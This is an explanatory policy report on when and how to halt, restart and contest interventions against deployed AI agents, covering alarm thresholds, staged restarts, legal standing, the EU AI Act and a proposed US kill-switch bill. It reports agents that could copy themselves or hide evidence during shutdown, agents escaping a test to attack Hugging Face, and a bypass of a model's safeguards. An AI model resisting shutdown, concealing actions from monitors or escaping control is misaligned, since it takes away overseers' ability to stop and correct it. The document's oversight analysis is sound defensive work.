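A monitor's alarm is rarely certain to be correct. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about a group of agents. If the alarm is true, the agents will cause €2 million of harm for every hour they run. If it is false, halting them will cost their users €1 million an hour in lost business. Checking the alarm takes equally long whether or not the agents are running.

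Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true. Letting the agents run costs an average of 2*p* million euros an hour, while halting them costs 1 − *p* million. Halting is therefore cheaper when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is more than one third. If *p* is 40%, for example, a three-hour review would cost an average of €2.4 million with the agents running and €1.8 million with them halted.

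With these costs, the body should sometimes halt agents even when an alarm is probably false. About 31% of the final alerts from the three-stage monitor described earlier were real, which would fall just short of the threshold, so an analyst should quickly check each alert before halting anything.

The calculation changes if the halt itself does damage. Suppose an abrupt stop ruins half-finished tasks worth €1.5 million, whether or not the alarm is true. A halt for a three-hour review then makes sense only if 6*p* > 3(1 − *p*) + 1.5, which requires *p* to be above one half. A halt that leaves some agents running elsewhere also needs stronger evidence, because it prevents less harm.

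| Type of halt, with a three-hour review | Halt if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Stops all the harm and causes none | 33% |
| Stops only half the harm | 50% |
| Stops all the harm but causes €1.5 million of damage | 50% |
| Stops half the harm and causes €1.5 million of damage | 75% |

With the €1.5 million of damage, the length of the review now matters too. If the review takes only one hour, the threshold rises from 33% to 83%, because the halt has less time to prevent harm. If it takes half an hour, the halt can prevent at most €1 million of harm, so it is never worth its cost.

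An orderly shutdown may be better than either extreme. Suppose spending 15 minutes on it reduces the damage from €1.5 million to €300,000. The threshold for a three-hour review then drops from 50% to about 37%, even though any harm continues for those 15 minutes. But agents that resist control could use the time to copy themselves or hide evidence. It would be safer to block those agents' payments and outside messages immediately and then deal with their unfinished tasks.

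The body will not have such exact figures for a real alarm. It could estimate *p* from how often similar alarms have proved true, and ask deployers in advance what an hour's halt would cost them, although they have an incentive to exaggerate. When a mistake could kill people, average costs are a poor guide, and the body should halt agents on weaker evidence unless halting them is equally dangerous.

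### Conditions for a restart

Restarting agents on a timer works when the halt was only meant to give people time, as in the stock market. If the agents have a fault, they will still have it when the timer runs out. In that case, the oversight body should set conditions for restarting, as the FAA did, and first confirm that the old activity has ended. Lu recommends that a verifier independent of the shutdown software check for running programs, pending tasks and remaining access. Without this check, the restarted agents may run alongside copies that never stopped.

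Before restarting anything, the deployer should save what an investigator would need for a replay, along with a list of unfinished tasks and promises to other companies. It should also record the halt, including which controls it used and when each took effect. Without that record, an investigator may mistake the effects of the halt for the agents' own behaviour.

Suspending an agent's account is better than deleting it if the agent may restart later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent's credentials (registered, active, suspended and retired), partly so that withdrawing access does not destroy the audit trail. When the agent returns, it should receive new credentials so that a forgotten copy of the agent cannot use the old ones. Its saved memory needs a review before it restarts, since that memory may contain the planted instruction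 or mistaken belief that caused the incident.

Someone other than the deployer should then test the repair. After an interaction incident, they should test the agents together, because the café chain's new software might work with the old version of the wholesaler's agent but fail if the wholesaler has also changed its agent's replies.

AI already has one example of a conditional return, though no statute required any of the steps involved. The US government had justified its order against Fable 5 by citing a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, but trained a filter to block it. According to Perez, the government validated the filter, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

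Agents should usually return in stages too. Grid operators reconnect customers in blocks after a blackout, because too much demand at once could bring the grid down again. If a thousand buying agents restarted together, they might all repeat their failed orders in the same minute.

Restarting agents in stages also limits the damage from an incomplete repair, but a small first stage can miss a fault. Suppose the fault independently affects one agent in 50 each day. The chance that no agent shows it on the first day is 82% if ten agents are restarted (0.98¹⁰), but only 13% if 100 are (0.98¹⁰⁰). Faults between agents are even harder to find in a small stage, because ten agents form only 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. It would therefore be better to restart whole groups that normally trade with one another than to pick agents at random.

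At each stage of a restart, the body should set a limit that triggers a new halt. The café chain might restart its agents in five cafés, together with the wholesaler's selling agent, and stop them again if any café places a second coffee order before the first is delivered. If a week passes without such an order, the chain could add the next 20 cafés.

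## Who has standing to order, request or contest an intervention

Standing over an intervention consists of four rights that a law can grant separately: to order a halt, to request one, to take part in an inquiry, and to contest a decision. For example, a café chain can halt its own agents if a café places a second order too soon, but it has no right to stop its wholesaler's selling agent. The candidates for each right are the agent's developer and deployer, infrastructure providers such as cloud and payment companies, sector regulators, a central AI authority, outsiders the agent affects, and foreign states.

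Oil refineries show why it helps to separate the right to request an intervention from the right to order one. According to Perez, after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, while the qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. The employee nearest a leak may notice it first, but the operator is more likely to know how to stop the unit safely.

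### Who may order a halt

| Candidate | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It can cut off access to the model within minutes | It may stop thousands of unrelated customers, and it knows little about their agents' tasks |
| Deployer | It knows the agent's tasks and can finish or undo them safely | It pays for the halt, while others may bear the harm |
| Infrastructure provider | It can stop an agent whose owner nobody can identify | It handles traffic or payments without knowing their purpose |
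| Sector regulator | It knows what a halt would cost a bank or a hospital | Its power ends at the edge of its sector |
| Central AI authority | It can direct companies in several sectors at once | It may not understand the services it interrupts, and a government could misuse the power |
| Affected outsider | It often notices the harm first | It could shut down a competitor |
| Foreign state | Its residents may suffer most of the harm | Its orders may have no force where the agent runs, and it may favour its own companies |

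Developers, deployers and infrastructure providers can usually stop the part of the system they control, because they own it or their contracts allow it. Deciding who can compel them to do so is harder, but within one industry the sector regulator seems the best choice. When agents in banking, retail and transport disrupt one another, a central authority is hard to avoid, because each sector regulator could stop only a few of them.

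Few AI laws give anyone the power to stop a deployed system. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Of these, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. California's law, by contrast, makes a provider revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

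The count slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are state laws about companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the figure seven of 28. Perez also left out laws on particular activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so the survey does not measure how much sector regulators could already do.

Even a broad power may be hard to use in an emergency. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work, because the law makes no particular agency responsible. Vietnam's law is clearer. It requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident, and lets the competent agencies require them to suspend or recall the system.

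### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, for use by people whom the deployer appoints. Public authorities have separate powers:

- Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act's rules. It sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days, and can restrict or ban the system itself if the company does nothing.
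- Under Article 82, the authority can require action on a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.
- Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

Perez's main criticism is that none of these powers lets an authority use the built-in stop. An authority could still order a company to switch its agent off, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers already use. But the procedure starts with an evaluation and gives the company time to comply, so it would be too slow to stop a loop that empties a warehouse overnight.

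Giving officials remote control of the stop button would probably be unwise, because they might stop a courier's agent during a vaccine delivery, and attackers would try to steal their access. Letting officials order the deployer to press the button within minutes would give them most of the same control. The law would also need to specify which authority gives the order. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office could delay intervention against agents.

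Neither approach would work if no one could find the deployer. Perez notes that no law in his survey lets an authority direct the companies that run the servers or supply the computing power. When the Conficker worm spread from 2008, security firms and internet registries had to contain it through a voluntary coalition, which any member could leave. Perez proposes giving an authority emergency power to direct such companies. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority showed that the order was still necessary.

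### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down its AI system, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

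The secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended

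None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing". It would be better for the bill to state that the exception ends once a test affects outsiders.

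The bill would do little about interaction incidents, because each order goes to one company and concerns only that company's system, and the secretary can act only after a listed event. If pricing agents from 50 companies together kept petrol expensive, each might be pursuing the goal its operator had set.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, raises two other objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough against an intrusion, and he expects companies to adopt no safeguards beyond those required. The events of July support the first objection, since OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped and disclosed it. The second seems weaker, because Perez's incident study suggests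 that many agentic systems lack even a basic way to stop them.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that proposals under discussion for the next Congress include a shutdown capability, but that members have not agreed on what a final AI law should contain.

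### The June 2026 export directive

The US government had already halted two models without any such law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring it to get a licence before transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Within hours, the company had withdrawn both models for all users.

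The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export control law.

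According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter's legal basis is doubtful. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that using a model counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

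The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. In his view, a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could block such answers.

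David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past the filters that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in a statute.

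According to Mayer Brown, the government first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. Wider access returned after the company had trained its new filter. The directive stopped the models quickly, but it is a poor precedent because the letter gave no details of the danger and no published standard for lifting the order. It may also have hindered the repair, because controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed for it, as Rozenshtein warned.

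### Stopping an attack in self-defence

An affected outsider can protect its own systems without a government order. Hugging Face stopped the July attack this way, without knowing whose agents were attacking it. It could remove the intruders and replace stolen credentials, but US computer crime law would generally have barred it from breaking into the attackers' servers to shut the agents down.

Even a company's right to block visitors can be uncertain. LinkedIn tried to stop the firm hiQ from automatically collecting its users' public profiles. According to Perez, an appeals court twice upheld an order against the block, and it took more than five years before another ruling upheld LinkedIn's contract terms and the companies settled. A law on agents could state explicitly that any organisation may block an agent that is attacking or overloading its systems. A general right to exclude agents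 would be riskier, because a dominant marketplace could use it to keep out shopping agents that compare its prices with those of its rivals.

### Who may request a halt

There is a good case for letting anyone request an intervention, because a bad request does little harm if the authority can refuse it. Requesters differ in their evidence and motives. A developer may know that a model update is faulty, but might blame deployers for its own mistake. A deployer has logs of its dealings with another firm's agent, but is sometimes in a commercial dispute with that firm. Infrastructure providers can report unusual traffic even if they can't explain it. A sector regulator may need another authority to stop agents outside its sector, but might exaggerate the danger to protect its own industry. Foreign states can make requests for residents who would struggle to find the right office abroad, but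 may want to slow a rival country's industry.

A company may be afraid to refuse a request from a central AI authority. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, but did so under protest. Requests like this can be useful in an emergency, but they bypass the reasons, time limits and appeals that should accompany an order. An authority should have to put such requests in writing and publish them later.

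Outsiders affected by the agents are the most likely to notice harm that companies miss, but often have no one to report it to. If they could request interventions, though, a retailer might demand a halt to its rival's agents on the busiest shopping day of the year. An authority could prioritize requests by the strength of their evidence, perhaps answering within an hour if two companies' logs matched and within a few days if it had only one person's account.

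The EU AI Act gives outsiders much weaker standing. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a person who complains about misuse of their personal data can go to court if the regulator does not handle the complaint or report on its progress within three months.

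The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and many interaction incidents involve no breach. The café chain's customers could not have identified one, because every agent followed its instructions and none was likely to be high-risk. Article 89 lets companies that build systems on general-purpose models complain to the AI Office about the models' developers. It does not mention companies that are only victims, such as Hugging Face.

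Perez suggests that when a deployer presents credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The same should apply when outsiders present such evidence. An investigative board that cannot halt agents itself could also send its evidence to the sector regulator, which would have to act or explain its refusal within hours. This would keep the board separate from the regulator, the same separation that makes companies more willing to talk to the NTSB than to the FAA.

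### Why scattered victims rarely reach a federal court

Someone whose request fails might think of suing. To bring a case in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing in court, which has three tests:

1. Injury: the plaintiff has suffered a concrete, personal harm or will suffer one imminently.
2. Causation: the harm is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and not to independent choices by others.
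3. Redress: a ruling in the plaintiff's favour would probably remedy the harm.

Suppose 400 pharmacies run purchasing agents that react to one another's orders. When orders for an inhaler rise briefly, the agents mistake this for a sign of shortage, and each buys a few extra boxes. The price rises everywhere, and a patient whose pharmacy uses no agent pays $15 more.

The patient passes the first test, since courts accept small financial losses. But she would struggle with causation, because no single pharmacy's extra boxes moved the price noticeably. She would also struggle with redress, because if a court halted one agent, the other 399 would keep buying. She could try to sue all 400 pharmacies, but she would first have to find them, and a lawyer would cost far more than $15.

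In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim from environmental groups that wanted Washington state's regulators to limit greenhouse gases from five oil refineries. The refineries produced about 6% of the state's emissions, and the court held that the link to local harm was too weak when so many other sources had contributed. Courts sometimes grant states standing more readily. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's failure to regulate emissions from new cars, partly because a state has its own territory to protect.

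Near misses usually fail the injury test. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them had standing over the false reports because the agency had sent those reports to businesses. It held that the other 6,332 lacked standing because the same error in their files had caused them no concrete harm. People whose data a runaway agent had copied but not yet used could lack standing for the same reason.

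It is also hard to get a court to review an agency's inaction. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. Congress could change this by requiring the agency to act in defined circumstances, though a plaintiff would still have to show an injury.

A more promising remedy is to let a public body sue on everyone's behalf, since the federal government doesn't have to show a personal injury to enforce its own laws. The EU also lets approved consumer organisations seek court orders against breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers collectively, without proving any individual's loss. But these suits would help the patient only if the pharmacies had broken a rule, and buying a few extra inhalers may not break one.

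### Who may contest a decision

Companies that lose business because of a halt pass the three tests for standing much more easily than people who would be harmed if the agents kept running. A single party ordered the halt, the company's accounts show the losses, and a court can remove the cause by cancelling the order.

The best-known example followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Department of the Interior ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling there. Hornbeck Offshore Services sued because its customers had stopped work, although it operated supply vessels rather than rigs. In June a district court blocked the moratorium, criticising the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

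Hornbeck won its case, but this did not restart the drilling because the department withdrew its order and issued a new one to the same effect. The district judge held the department in contempt of court, but an appeals court disagreed, since the ruling had covered only the first order. Perez adds that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the moratorium was probably not the only cause.

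An authority that halted every buying agent on a particular model because one had looped might lose in court for the same reason as the department. It should record which agents share the faulty version or settings and leave the others running. This is harder when an incident arises from interactions between agents, since each may be harmless alone. The authority would need to show the pattern between them, which is another reason to keep linked records.

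Different candidates would contest different decisions:

| Candidate | What it might contest | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An order to withdraw its model | It can test the authority's technical claims | It may use appeals to delay a necessary halt |
| Deployer | A halt that stops its agents | It knows what the halt costs | Thousands of deployers could flood the authority with appeals |
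| Infrastructure provider | An order to cut off a customer | It can point out unrelated services that would fail | It may be protecting a valuable customer |
| Sector regulator | A central halt that endangers its sector | It understands hospitals or banks better | Public bodies in court against each other lose time |
| Central AI authority | A company's decision to restart | It can compare evidence from several firms | It should order a new halt itself if it has the power |
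| Affected outsider | A refusal to halt, or an early restart | Nobody else may speak for those at risk | Competitors could pose as victims |
| Foreign state | A halt that cuts off its public services | Its hospitals may depend on the model | Courts are poor places to settle diplomatic disputes |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives an order could contest it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives no such route to customers or to people who want a halt to continue.

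A company could therefore wait up to seven days (168 hours) for the secretary's first answer. If a halt cost users €1 million an hour, as in the earlier false-alarm example, a mistaken one would cost them €168 million by then. Perez observes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. If orders expired after 72 hours unless the secretary renewed them with fresh evidence, the same mistaken halt would cost €72 million and end without an appeal.

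Others may try to contest an order even when the company does not. Anthropic complied with the June directive and tried to restore access through negotiation, but a firm called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, Harvard Law Review reports. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again eight days later, far sooner than courts usually decide such cases. Challengers are also limited to narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review agencies.

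Foreign users have even fewer options. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other countries grew warier of US control over the AI systems they use after the government restricted new models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch". A duty to warn foreign governments before a halt, and to exempt emergency services where possible, would address that worry better than reassurance.

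### Who may take part in an inquiry

A participant in an inquiry can examine evidence and suggest questions without controlling the conclusions. Developers and deployers have the most useful knowledge but also the strongest motive to influence the findings. The NTSB keeps the parties to its investigations out of its analysis for the same reason. Infrastructure providers can supply records that developers and deployers could not alter, although this may expose other customers' data. A sector regulator or central AI authority can explain the rules but should have no control over an inquiry that may criticise it.

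It is harder to decide what standing outsiders should have. Hugging Face could have contributed logs and investigators, while thousands of patients who overpaid for inhalers would have little evidence to offer other than receipts. An oversight body could admit outsiders who hold important evidence and let one consumer group represent the rest. Foreign states may also hold evidence or have citizens among the victims. Aviation has a treaty system for deciding each state's role.

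### How aviation shares an investigation between countries

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives each country closely connected to an accident a role in the investigation.

| State | Connection | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The accident happened on its territory | Opens and leads the investigation, and may hand all or part of it to another state |
| Registry | The aircraft is on its national register | Appoints a representative, and leads if the accident happened outside any state's territory |
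| Operator | The airline has its main place of business there | Appoints a representative |
| Design | The organisation responsible for the design is there | Appoints a representative |
| Manufacture | The company responsible for final assembly is there | Appoints a representative |

These representatives can bring technical advisers, who often come from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, and obtain the relevant documents. The state leading the investigation sends them its draft report and normally allows 60 days for comments. It must then amend the report or, if a state wishes, attach that state's comments. A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries can send an expert with more limited access.

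A state can hand leadership of an air accident investigation to another state that is better placed to run it. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 of the 298 people on board. But the leading state keeps considerable control. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the second 737 MAX crash, and the NTSB took part because Boeing is American. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report had left out its comments and said too little about the pilots' performance, so it published the comments itself.

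### A case in three countries

Suppose a Dutch flower importer runs a buying agent built on an American company's model. The agent reserves cargo space on flights from Nairobi, including some extra in case prices rise. Kenyan exporters' agents interpret the shrinking supply as a shortage and reserve extra space too. Within a day, the agents have booked all the space, but half of it flies empty, and 200 Kenyan growers lose $4 million worth of roses.

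Annex 13 does not cover this, but a similar agreement for AI agents might assign the roles as follows:

| Role | Closest match | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Kenya, where the roses spoiled | The agent and the booking system may run on servers in other countries |
| Registry | None | No country keeps a national register of agents |
| Operator | The Netherlands | The Kenyan exporters operated agents too |
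| Design | The United States, for the model | The Dutch importer chose the agent's tools and instructions |
| Manufacture | No clear match | Several companies may have assembled the software |

If the exporters' agents ran on a Chinese model, China would have a claim to be a second state of design. And if the same fault spoiled goods in 40 countries, each could claim to be the state of occurrence.

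Kenya has the strongest claim to lead, but it would have little of the evidence. After a plane crash, the wreckage is usually in the country that investigates. Kenya would have the spoiled roses and its exporters' logs, but the importer's logs would be in the Netherlands and the model in the United States. EU data protection law might restrict what the Dutch could send. If the US government had imposed a directive like June's on the model, Kenyan investigators could not have tested it without a US licence.

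Annex 13 covers only investigations, so it also doesn't settle who could order a halt. After the second 737 MAX crash, each regulator decided separately when to ground the aircraft. Kenya could stop its airlines from accepting the Dutch agent's bookings, and the Netherlands could order the importer to switch the agent off. The United States could make the developer withdraw the model, but every other customer would lose it too. Courts disagree about whether one country's order should apply everywhere. Perez contrasts Canada's Supreme Court, which upheld an order for Google to remove certain search results worldwide, with the EU's Court of Justice, which declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

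A workable rule would let the country where the harm occurred open the inquiry, and require the deployer's country to collect evidence within its own borders for that inquiry. Both would need full access to the combined record, and the developer's country would appoint a representative. The three governments should agree in advance to have logs preserved within a day of a request. Otherwise the importer's software might delete the booking records while officials in Nairobi and The Hague decide who should ask for them.
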